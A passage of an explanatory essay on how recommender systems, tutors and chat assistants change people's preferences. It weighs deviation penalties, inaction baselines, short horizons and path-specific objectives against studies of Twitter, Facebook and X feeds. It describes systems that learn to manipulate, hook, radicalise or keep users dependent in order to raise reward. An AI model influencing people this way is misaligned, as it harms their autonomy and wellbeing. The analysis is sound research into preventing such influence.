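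The size of a preference change doesn't show whether the influence was good or bad either, since a good lesson and a successful manipulation might move someone's preferences by the same amount. In the discussion under the post, Armstrong argued that a penalty requires some understanding of what effects mean, because killing a pedestrian is far worse than startling a pigeon. Vika replied that a good deviation measure can distinguish these by size, because hitting a pedestrian removes more options, but that impact measures are still unlikely to work without any such understanding.

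### Changing the reward or restarting the baseline

To protect the effects the designer wants to last, the post recommends the repair proposed for the Vase world, which combines an inaction baseline with reward in every state where the task is complete. Suppose the tutor earned r points for every step at which the pupil still had her extra interest. Leaving the lesson's effect in place would score 5r − 15β, and undoing it in step 2 would score r − 3β. Leaving it in place is better whenever r is greater than 3β, which is also the condition for the lesson to be worth giving.

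With a person, however, this repair brings back lock-in. If r is 4 and β is 1, every step of extra interest earns the tutor a net point. If the pupil starts to prefer history, the tutor has a reason to stop her from changing her mind. Rewarding the tutor for what the pupil knows rather than what she likes would reduce this problem, but the reward would then no longer protect her interest in chemistry from the penalty.

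The post also proposes restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the pupil enrols, she is compared with how she would develop from that point if the tutor did nothing more. The lesson then has a penalty of 3β. Undoing its effect would take her away from the new baseline for four steps and bring the total to 15β, so the tutor leaves the effect in place. Until a reward arrives, the agent still has a reason to correct any unwanted influence.

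Vika limits this proposal to tasks with infrequent rewards, and says it needs rollouts at each restart to catch delayed effects. A recommender that receives a reward for every click would restart its baseline almost constantly, which turns it into the stepwise baseline. Another problem is specific to people. If a system manipulates a customer into buying something, the sale restarts the comparison from her manipulated state, so helping her recover would count as a deviation.

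The table applies the penalties to the running example. Deviation is measured by absolute difference, and totals cover five steps and are in multiples of β. In each pair, the system has a reason to prefer the behaviour with the lower total. The population row assumes that every viewer receives the same treatment, except in the last column. In the row where the baseline restarts, a reward arrives in step 1 only when the system pushes the viewer by 3. That row has the best incentives, but it loses its advantage if rewards are frequent or if the push was manipulative.

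| What the system's effect is compared with | Leave her alone / hold her at 0 | Keep a push of 3 / undo it | Leave the fan club's effect / correct it | Swap two viewers' tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting taste | 15 / 0 | 30 / 18 | 25 / 19 | Penalised |
| Her natural course | 0 / 15 | 15 / 3 | 10 / 4 | Penalised |
| The population's natural course | 0 / 15 | 15 / 3 | 10 / 4 | Not penalised |
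| Her natural course, restarted at each reward | 0 / 15 | 3 / 15 | 10 / 4 | Penalised |
| A no-op in the latest step, without rollouts | 0 / 5 | 3 / 6 | 0 / 0 | Penalised |
| A no-op in the latest step, with summed rollouts | 0 / 15 | 15 / 27 | 10 / 16 | Penalised |

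## Removing the motive to influence instead of penalising the influence

A penalty discourages a system from changing people but doesn't remove what the system gains by changing them. The system still scores higher by changing someone whenever the gain exceeds the penalty or the deviation measure misses the change. Some researchers would rather design the training so that the system gains nothing by influencing people.

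Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline can create an incentive to preserve, for example by rewarding a recommender for keeping a viewer's tastes as they were. Krueger and colleagues think having no incentive is often preferable, because they don't want to prevent people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

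### Training for the next step only

The simplest way to remove the motive is to shorten the period over which the system maximises reward. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses reward at the first step and makes up for it later, so a system trained to maximise only the next step's reward gains nothing by it. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this *hides* the incentive. Changing users would still improve the system's long-run performance, but training does not take that improvement into account.

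Changing the training method can bring back a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour, because it resembles giving up clicks today to make tomorrow's user easier to please. An agent trained only on present reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always learned to.

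The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's training still ignored the future. The selection step keeps the agents that are doing well, some of which do well because of their own earlier moves. A company would add a similar step if it trained each recommender on the next click but kept whichever version had the most active users after six months.

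Even without selection, the incentive sometimes came back. In three of five runs, an agent trained by Q-learning on present reward alone cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last move, cooperation usually followed cooperation, which earns 0, and defection usually followed defection, which earns −0.5. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates agents among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier moves. It greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in their simulated news recommender.

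### How the horizon affects influence

Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues explained why both sides were partly right. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system cannot learn a ten-step manipulation from five-step episodes. It also makes influence more worthwhile, because the system has more time to recover the initial loss from exerting it.

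Their two-state theorem, mentioned earlier alongside Bob's case, depends on that recovery. If a permanent change raises the average reward per step, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal, because the initial loss happens once while the gain accumulates. No initial loss is therefore large enough to protect the person at every horizon. For example, a change that loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point per step increases total reward after about 1,000 more steps.

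But short horizons can still be unsafe despite the theorem, because some influence increases reward immediately and does harm later. In the clickbait example, with figures invented for illustration, a trusting reader gives a system 10 points for ordinary news and 12 for clickbait. A reader disillusioned by clickbait gives 5 points for news and fewer for clickbait. One step of news restores their trust.

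A system that considers only the next step shows clickbait whenever a reader is trusting. Its score then alternates between 12 and 5 points, an average of 8.5, while showing only ordinary news would earn 10 per step. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 17, and news followed by clickbait earns 22. A system that plans two steps ahead and replans after each step therefore chooses news every time and never shows the clickbait.

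Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons for its recommender, partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. They add that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to addict users, a strategy that takes too many steps for a short-horizon system to discover.

In other cases, influence increases total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them takes two steps and loses 10 points at each, then the reward starts at 9 and falls by 1 at every step.

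| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from leaving alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influence is not yet possible | 1 |
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better policy only at horizons from 6 to 15. A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 to 10 as a precaution would therefore create the incentive to influence. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect to meet it in practice.

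### Cutting the path through the person

Shortening the horizon stops a system from planning anything, including the harmless parts of its task. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing only the planning that relies on influencing the person.

The first step is to mark part of the environment as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might qualify, since designers can't agree on how to rank them and it may be unethical to write a ranking into a system.

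The designer then draws a *causal influence diagram*, in which nodes stand for the agent's action, the reward and the relevant parts of the world, and an arrow means that one thing affects another. In a recommender, one path runs from the recommendation directly to the click, and another runs through the user's preferences to later clicks. In a diagram with a single decision, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path runs from its action through that thing to the reward.

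Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows that lead from the agent's action, directly or indirectly, into the delicate state. In practice, the designer chooses a default action and works out how the person would develop under it. The *path-specific objective* then scores each possible action as

score(a) = expected total reward if the agent takes a, with the person's state at each step set to what it would have been under the default action

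The reward still depends on people's preferences, so the system gains by giving them what they like. Changing what they like doesn't increase its reward, because the reward calculation leaves out that change.

In the first experiment, set in a small world, an agent has to fetch an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. If the designers should have included a penalty of 11 for pushing the person but left it out, the agent's true score is −1. Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the short route whatever it does. That makes the short route worth nothing, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1, which is also its true score.

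The agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged by accident and then took the open path. It averaged a reward of 1.43 and a true score of 0.9. An agent with no motive to control the person's location also has no motive to pull them out of the river. Similarly, a path-specific system would have no reason to manipulate a customer's preferences or to help her recover from someone else's manipulation.

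This method suits a tutoring system less well. In the earlier example, the tutor earned its reward because a lesson raised the pupil's interest in chemistry and she then enrolled in a course. If her interest is part of the delicate state, the reward is calculated as if the lesson had left it unchanged, so there is no enrolment and the lesson earns nothing. To reward the lesson, the designer has to leave her interest out of the delicate state, but the tutor then regains its motive to influence her interest by any means.

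### The baseline returns as a natural distribution

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their aim both from trying not to influence a person's state and from trying to keep it constant. They describe side-effect penalties, including the one for recommenders by Carroll and his co-authors, as avoiding change "for whatever reason". Yet they need a baseline too, since someone has to say how the person would have developed under the default. They call this the *natural distribution* and suggest three ways to estimate it:

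- simulate the person under a default policy that the designer trusts;
- apply a simple rule for how the state usually changes;
- hold the state fixed, for instance at its initial value.

Farquhar and colleagues consider simulation the most principled way to make the estimate. Whatever the method, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have a motive to influence people's preferences. Experiments alone cannot provide the estimate for more than one step ahead. The designer would need to know what a viewer would click after watching a video if her taste had developed as though she had never seen it, and no such viewer exists. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rely on simulation or on further assumptions.

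With a weight of 1, the 2022 penalty on distance from natural preferences is close to a path-specific objective. But the user's actual preferences still determine what they choose, so the recommender gains if those preferences lead them to items they would like under their natural preferences. A path-specific objective removes this remaining motive by also using choices predicted from the natural preferences.

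### Influence without a motive

The main objection to removing the motive is that a system can change people without one. Carroll and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, and their simulation supports it, since even the short-horizon recommender pushed users towards the tastes that were easiest to serve, though less strongly than the long-horizon one. Removing the motive also leaves the objective with no term that measures or limits the remaining influence.

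Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare stability to software that makes users type out a command before it deletes their files. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who intends to delete the files. They suggest political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already think for themselves under pressure from many directions. They also say stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree.

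In their second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested the assumption on the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever they see, and more active on the platform when they click. Population-based training, with selection every ten steps, creates the motive to change users. Farquhar and colleagues recomputed the selection scores using each of the three natural distributions and ran every version 100 times.

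All three methods reduced the drift in users' preferences, and simulation under a random recommender did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15% longer. So the motive to influence users had been causing part of the drift, but a good deal remained, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

A defender can reply that accidental influence is less dangerous than deliberate influence because training hasn't optimised it. When a system has a motive to influence people, training searches for the changes in them that earn the most reward. The smaller drift in this experiment supports the reply.

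Other results from the same simulation count against it. Preferences drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, as they do with an accurate recommender. Context swapping weakened the motive and slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommenders more accurate, and in the end preferences drifted further. The accidental influence therefore grew as the recommenders got better at their task. Training selected the recommendations that caused this influence, although it did not select them for that effect.

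Farquhar and colleagues warn that a recommender with no incentive to change anyone's politics could still radicalise users, if the articles they find most interesting also happen to radicalise people. In the clickbait example, a path-specific objective ignores the reader's disillusionment because that harm comes through a change in the reader's state. It therefore scores clickbait at 12 and news at 10 every time. Cutting the path removes the long-term harm of influence from the score along with the gain. Carroll and colleagues likewise group path-specific objectives with scoring by natural preferences, which also favours clickbait.

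No one knows how much accidental influence real systems have. The simulation's designers assumed that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic, so the simulation was certain to produce some drift.

### Whether the harm lies in the aim or in the change

These technical differences reflect a disagreement about what is wrong with influencing people. If the wrong lies in using someone's mind as a means to more clicks, removing the motive removes the wrong, and a reader who changes her mind after an honest article has no complaint. If the harm lies in what happens to the person, the motive matters only because it can cause that harm, since someone radicalised by accident ends up just as radical as someone radicalised for profit.

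Definitions of influence follow the same division. Farquhar and colleagues ask whether the agent could gain by controlling the person's state. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether every optimal policy changes how the person develops, even by accident. For example, if a system is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible and its actions shift someone's preferences, the objective creates an incentive for influence under their definition, although the system gains nothing from the shift. They chose the broader definition partly because Farquhar and colleagues' simulation suggested that people's preferences may not be stable.

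A constructed example shows what each approach misses. At the first of five steps, a recommender chooses one of three videos to show a viewer, and at the other four it shows ordinary videos.

- An ordinary video earns 5 clicks and leaves her taste alone.
- A popular one earns 5.1 and happens to raise her taste for the genre by 3, which doesn't affect later clicks.
- A "hook" earns only 4, but it also raises her taste by 3 and brings 2 extra clicks at every later step.

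The penalty uses the inaction baseline, so either push loses the system 15β over the five steps.

| What the recommender maximises | Ordinary | Popular | Hook | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks | 25 | 25.1 | 32 | Hook |
| The next step's clicks only | 5 | 5.1 | 4 | Popular |
| All clicks, penalty with β = 0.1 | 25 | 23.6 | 30.5 | Hook |
| All clicks, penalty with β = 0.5 | 25 | 17.6 | 24.5 | Ordinary |
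| Path-specific objective | 25 | 25.1 | 24 | Popular |
| Path-specific objective, penalty with β = 0.1 | 25 | 23.6 | 22.5 | Ordinary |

The small penalty stops the recommender from changing the viewer's taste by accident, but not when the change is profitable. The path-specific objective removes the motive to change the viewer's taste, but the recommender will still show a video that happens to change it if that video gains a tenth of a click. If the harm lies only in the aim, showing the popular video is acceptable and the path-specific objective is enough. If the harm lies in the change, the designer also needs a penalty, but it can be much smaller because it no longer has to outweigh the gains from hooking the viewer. Combining the two still requires an estimate of how the viewer would have developed without the recommender, and an error in that estimate would now affect both the score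 and the penalty.

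## What "doing nothing" means for a person who already uses the system

Both inaction baselines need a no-op, and a path-specific objective needs a default action, which is much the same thing. A no-op is easy to define for a robot in a room, because someone can switch the robot off. It is harder to define for an app that a person has opened every morning for six years, because if the app goes blank tomorrow, she will notice and do something else with the half hour. Much of the disagreement about penalising preference change depends on whether a mind has a usable inaction baseline, since without one there is no natural course from which to measure departures.

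### Five candidates

A designer could treat any of these as the no-op:

- random items, the choice Carroll and his co-authors made in 2022;
- a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first;
- no account at all;
- an earlier version of the system;
- silence, if the system is a chat assistant.

A random feed removes the influence of the recommender's choices, but the items still influence users. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the drift towards 80 degrees that counted as natural was an effect of the random feed. The contents of such a feed also depend on what people upload. A random feed is at least possible to build. Kalra (2024), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, reports an experiment with 5 million users that replaced the ranking algorithm of a TikTok-like platform in India with random content.

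A chronological feed depends on whom the person follows, so it can be very different from a random one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that about 50% of the posts in American users' algorithmic feeds in 2023 were political, compared with about 46% in their chronological feeds. Suppose that a user's interest in politics, on a scale from 0 to 100, settles at the percentage of political posts she sees, and that 10% of all posts on the platform are political (an invented figure). Her interest would then settle at 50 with the algorithmic feed, 46 with the chronological feed and 10 with a random feed. Her deviation is therefore 4 if the no-op is the chronological feed and 40 if it is the random one. With the random feed as the no-op, the system could reduce its penalty by hiding politics from someone who had chosen to follow politicians.

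When doing nothing means having no account, people fill some of the time with other apps. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the vote. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, extra time on other social media and news apps came to about 26% of normal Facebook use and 57% of normal Instagram use. Part of this no-op was time on YouTube, which has its own recommender.

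If "doing nothing" means running an earlier version of the system, the baseline depends on which version the designer chooses. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked 40 news organisations and found that user reactions to their Facebook posts fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to non-news pages rose. Reactions to news rose again after Meta reversed its policy in 2025. A user's "natural" interest in news would therefore look quite different under the 2020 system than under the 2024 one.

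Silence is the least convincing candidate for "doing nothing". If someone asks a chat assistant whether a mole on her arm looks dangerous and gets no reply, she may see a doctor, ask a friend, search the web or forget about it. Each could leave her with different beliefs and worries, and not answering a direct question also communicates something. A designer could instead compare the assistant's answer with a page of search results or an older model's answer, but those would also influence her.

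The choice might matter less than these examples suggest if the alternatives all affected people in much the same way. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes a 2024 trial that replaced the default feeds of people who used Facebook, X and Reddit with one of several redesigned ones. Every redesign reduced *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant. The two largest reductions were about 0.04 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. The trial was too small to show whether the choice among the redesigns matters. The redesigns were also all deliberate changes to the feed, so none of them would count as doing nothing.

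### Groups kept off the algorithm

Twitter came closest to creating a real inaction baseline for a feed. When it began personalising its home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the chronological version. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a 4% sample of the other users. They counted how many people in each group saw tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

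Ranking increased the reach of most parties' tweets, and in six of the seven countries the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, the increase was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones. Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians.

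The holdout users had never had a ranked timeline, so they could have shown how people's views develop without one. But the study measured only what people saw, not what they thought or wanted. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm kept changing in response to the test.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment on Twitter that also used a chronological baseline. Engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Asking users what they prefer is useful because it lets them judge the difference between the feeds, whereas a penalty only measures its size.

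Other audits use automated accounts instead of recruiting people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes such work, including "counterfactual bots" that help separate an algorithm's effect from the user's own behaviour. A bot can record the feed someone would have had, but it can't show how that feed would have changed the person's preferences, because it has no preferences itself.

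### Switching the feed off, and switching it on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some volunteers' Facebook and Instagram feeds from ranked to chronological for about three months. The study had around 40,000 participants, and those with the chronological feed spent about half as much time on the platforms, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*.

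Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and nearly halved users' exposure to uncivil content. Yet the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or participation. Cunningham (2023) argues that "no effect" in these experiments should be read as "no effect larger than about 0.03 SD".

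These volunteers had already used the ranked feed, sometimes for years, so their results show what happens when someone stops using it. That may differ from what would have happened if they had never started. Gauthier and colleagues could study switching in both directions because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They recruited active users in the United States in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly three quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand.

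The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD). The middle column compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with similar people who stayed on the chronological feed. The last column gives the same comparison for people who began on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
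| Conservative views on policy and current news, combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the middle column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the final column is. A shift of 0.12 SD is modest, since it would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile, but it took only seven weeks.

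Switching the algorithm off did not undo a shift of that size. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD for the effect of switching off on the combined measure, and a full reversal would have been about −0.12. But Gauthier and colleagues did not observe anyone starting to use the algorithm and then stopping. The people who switched off may have been less affected in the first place, leaving less to reverse. People who choose a chronological feed are slightly older and better educated than those who choose the algorithm. Reweighting the sample for such differences did not remove the asymmetry between switching on and switching off, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that traits they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for one group for seven weeks and then off, and compare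 that group with one that stayed off throughout.

The study's explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. By the end of the study, participants who had moved to the algorithmic feed would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds than those who had never moved. This figure is less certain than the attitude results because it comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension. Continuing to follow these accounts would also help to explain, at least for political opinions, why the 2020 experiment found so little effect. It doesn't explain the null result on polarisation, because switching on X's algorithm didn't change polarisation either.

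### What the X experiment implies for changing people back

An inaction baseline gives a system little reason to undo effects that soon fade. But the X results suggest that some influence persists for at least seven weeks after the feed changes. A system penalised for each week of deviation would therefore keep losing reward even after it withdrew, unless it actively moved the person's preferences back towards the baseline.

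Such a push can work. The Decoder describes an experiment on 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. Users' negative feelings towards the other party fell when researchers filtered hostile partisan posts out of their feeds, and rose when researchers amplified those posts. The researchers had to select content for its effect on people's attitudes, which a penalty on preference change is supposed to discourage.

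The accounts a user follows allow a gentler option. Like the fan club in the earlier example, an account that the recommender introduced once can keep influencing her after the recommender stops. A platform could list the accounts its algorithm introduced and ask her which ones to keep. This would give her a say, although the accounts would already have influenced her.

A stepwise penalty would mostly miss the accounts' influence, as it missed the fan club's. It would include that influence only if the rollouts predicted whom the user would follow and what those accounts would later post.

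### When the history is already shaped

"Doing nothing" could mean that a person never used the system or that she stops using it now. For a new user, both lead to the same outcome, but for an established user, the outcomes differ by whatever past influence of the system persists after she stops.

The viewer's taste rises by 1 at each step without help. A recommender has added a push of 1 at each of the first five steps, so her taste is now at 10 instead of 5. The designer needs a baseline for step 10. If the viewer had never used the recommender, her taste would be at 10 at that step. If she stops using it now and its effect lasts, her taste will be at 15. But if half of the accumulated effect wore off at each step, stopping now would bring her to about 10.2, close enough to 10 that the designer could use either baseline.

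Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, made a similar objection to the 2020 experiment, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. She said that thousands of users had joined very large groups before the test began, and that these groups would have flooded even a chronological feed with potentially problematic content. She also pointed out that Meta had already introduced aggressive measures against extreme posts, so the ranked feed in the comparison was not the usual one. Researchers who ran a companion experiment, which reduced how much content people saw from like-minded sources, noted that their results did not account for the "cumulative effects" of years of use, according to Engadget's *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds*.

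A designer who prefers the "never started" baseline has to estimate the person's original preferences from choices made under the system's influence. A platform can avoid this for future users by randomly assigning a few to a holdout group on their first day. The designer can then learn how newcomers' preferences develop on average without the system, but still has to guess how any particular user's would have developed.

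### When friends still use it

The algorithm still affects holdout users indirectly. Huszár and colleagues point out that their control group saw posts shared by people with ranked timelines. Iyer lists the same problem for the 2020 experiment, in which participants' friends mostly kept the ordinary feed.

Suppose ranking raises a user's interest in some topic by 3 points through her own feed and by 2 through what her friends share. Someone with the ranked feed ends up 5 points above her natural course, while someone in the holdout group ends up 2 above hers because her friends still influence her. The experiment measures an effect of 3, and a penalty that uses the holdout group as its baseline treats the other 2 as natural. If the penalty is calculated this way for every user, the system is never penalised for influence that travels through friends. Huszár and colleagues likewise expect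 their figures to understate the true effect.

This could help explain a conflict between two kinds of study. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) contrasts natural experiments, which tend to link social media to more hate crime, lower trust or greater polarisation, with randomised trials, which often find small effects or none. In a natural experiment, such as a platform's arrival in a region, a person's friends are affected too. But natural experiments may also last longer than the trials and take place in different countries, so the contrast does not show how much of the gap comes from spillover.

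Researchers could assign whole groups of friends to the same feed, as Iyer suggests. That would capture more of the spillover, but it would measure how a user would develop if neither she nor her friends had the system, rather than how she would develop if only she went without it. The individual comparison is more practical for a penalty on one user's recommendations, because the system controls those directly, but it leaves out too much of the spillover to judge a whole platform.

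### When stopping does harm

Most people can take a break from social media without serious harm. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which began with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, six weeks away had effects close to zero on polarisation and on views about the election's legitimacy. Leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of recent news by about 0.10 SD and may have made them slightly better at rejecting false stories. It also reduced their appetite for the platform, and after the payments for staying away ended, they spent 23% less time on Facebook than the control group.

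These results come from people who were willing to leave Facebook. About 673,000 users clicked on the invitation, and fewer than 53,000 of them agreed to take part and to deactivate their accounts for the money offered. Many of the others may have been busy, but they would also have included anyone who could not bear to stop.

For someone who depends on a system, doing nothing can be the harmful action. Imagine a lonely man who talks to a chat assistant every evening and has lost touch with his friends. His mood is 6 out of 10 while they talk, and it would fall to 2 for the next five weeks if the assistant went silent. If silence is the baseline and mood counts as part of his cognitive state, keeping him at 6 is a deviation of 4 each week, or 20 in total. Easing him off the conversations over five weeks, at a mood of 5, gives a total of 15. Abandoning him gives 0, so a penalty on deviation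 favours abandoning him. This is the same problem as the car on the winding road, with his low mood in place of the crash.

Comparing him with how he would be if he had never met the assistant avoids the crash. If he would have kept his friends and had a mood of 6, going silent now has a deviation of 20 and continuing as before has 0. But easing him off at a mood of 5 has a deviation of 5, so the penalty favours keeping him dependent. It would favour easing him off only if it also counted his reliance on the assistant and weighted it more heavily than a few worse weeks. The designer could instead define the no-op as a gradual withdrawal, just as a car's no-op might be to follow the road. Someone would then have to decide how gradual the withdrawal should be and what the user should have in his life by the end of it.

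### Whether the idea is still useful

The best defence of natural preference shifts is that a concept can be useful for analysis even when nobody can measure it. Carroll and colleagues mostly used the idea this way in 2024, when they hoped their work would provide "conceptual clarity". In their examples, they specify what happens if the system does nothing, so natural preferences are known exactly. They could therefore show that scoring by those preferences would still make Derek an unhappy poet, without estimating how a real person's preferences would change naturally.

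The defence does not extend to the choice of no-op. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same influence can seem desirable when a different story is told about the same mathematics. The label "do nothing" is also part of the story. If Bob's platform has shown him conspiracy videos for years, an engineer who does nothing leaves the videos running, and the "natural" Bob is a conspiracy theorist. We can use the model to work out the consequences of a given no-op, but not to justify choosing it.

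Imperfect no-ops may still be good enough for checking a system before release if the designer uses several. In the politics example, the algorithmic feed raises the user's interest compared with both the chronological and the random feed, so a reviewer can conclude that it pushes her towards politics without deciding which feed is natural. If her interest had settled at 30 instead, it would have been between the two baselines, and the reviewer could not have told which way the system was pushing her.

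The choice of no-op matters more in training, because the system adjusts to the size of the penalty, and in that example the size differs tenfold between two reasonable no-ops. An inaction baseline is therefore easiest to defend for new users of a feed, where the platform can run a holdout group from the first day. It is harder to defend for established users, whose past exposure affects even the chronological feed, and hardest for people who depend on a chat assistant, because the assistant's silence may harm them.

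## How to measure the distance between two states of mind

Once a designer has chosen a no-op, the penalty still depends on what a person wants now and what she would have wanted if the AI had taken the no-op. Nobody can observe either, so both have to be estimated, and a formula then has to turn the difference into a number. The estimates can be wrong, and the number can be misleading even when they are right.

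### Inferring tastes from choices

Carroll and colleagues built their 2022 user model from a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind language models. It learns from a platform's logs in three steps:

1. The network takes a user's history and outputs probabilities for the user's next taste.
2. An assumed *choice rule* converts these into probabilities for each item in the next feed.
3. Training adjusts the network so that the items people really picked receive high probabilities.

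The logs contain choices but no tastes, so the choice rule is the only link between the two:

chance of picking an item ∝ (its share of the feed) · e^(c · its value to the user)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and c sets how consistently people pick what they like.

The designer predicts the effects of a new recommender by running it on simulated users. In each round, the recommender supplies a feed, the user model samples a choice from its predictions, and the feed and choice become part of the user's history. Averaging many runs shows how the user's tastes are likely to develop.

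The network that infers a user's starting taste learns to predict her first choice from her later ones. The method then corrects this estimate using the first choice itself. Suppose a listener's later choices suggest a 60% chance that she began as a jazz fan and a 40% chance that she began as a folk fan. Her first choice was a folk album, which a folk fan is three times as likely to choose as a jazz fan. The weights become 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for jazz and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for folk, so the chance that she began as a folk fan rises to two thirds.

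No log records what would have happened in her natural course, so Carroll and colleagues train the last network to reproduce what did happen, given her estimated starting taste. In their experiments they could skip the full simulation because the random feed has the same mix of content for every user at every step. A chronological feed would require it because the content differs between users.

### What choices leave open

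Suppose a viewer picks crime dramas over equally common comedies three times out of four. Under the choice rule, c times the difference in value must then be about 1.1. A crime drama is therefore worth 1.1 more to her than a comedy if c is 1, but only 0.27 more if c is 4. Both explanations fit her clicks equally well, but a designer who assumes c is 1 when it is really 4 will overestimate any change in her liking fourfold.

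Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices. This ambiguity caused little trouble in their simulation, where every preference was a point on a circle and the network's estimates had to take the form of a few bell-shaped curves around that circle, but nobody knows what shape to assume for real people's preferences.

They argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. A standard algorithm can learn a choice rule and hidden changes together, but only if the changes follow a linear rule and the designer knows how many hidden variables there are. Their assumption is also weaker than those in the earlier simulations they cite, which specified in advance how preferences change.

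The network still estimated tastes nearly as well as a method that knew the users' true dynamics when its choice rule was moderately wrong. A worse rule led to worse estimates, but also to worse predictions of users' choices, which a company could notice and use to improve the rule. A company couldn't use this check to tell apart two rules that predict the same choices, as in the crime drama example.

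People's clicks change when the feed changes, even if their tastes stay the same, so a designer who dropped the choice rule and compared clicks directly could mistake a change in the feed for a change in taste.

The model also becomes less reliable when a new recommender differs from those in the logs. The simulation made this problem easier than it would be in practice. In about 40% of the logged steps, users saw the random feed, the feed that defines natural preferences, and in the rest they saw mixes of content picked at random. A real platform's logs would come mostly from recommenders trained to get clicks, and might contain hardly any random feeds.

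### What the estimated scores establish

The table compares estimated scores with true ones for four long-horizon recommenders. Two were trained with the users' true dynamics and two with the learned model. The sum again combines the scores under current, initial and natural preferences, and the distance is the current score minus the natural one.

| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum | True distance from natural | Estimated distance from natural |
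|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, true dynamics | 6.33 | 8.91 | 8.58 | 3.53 |
| No penalty, learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | 8.23 | 5.01 |
| Penalty, true dynamics | 16.05 | 14.87 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| Penalty, learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | 1.05 | 1.37 |

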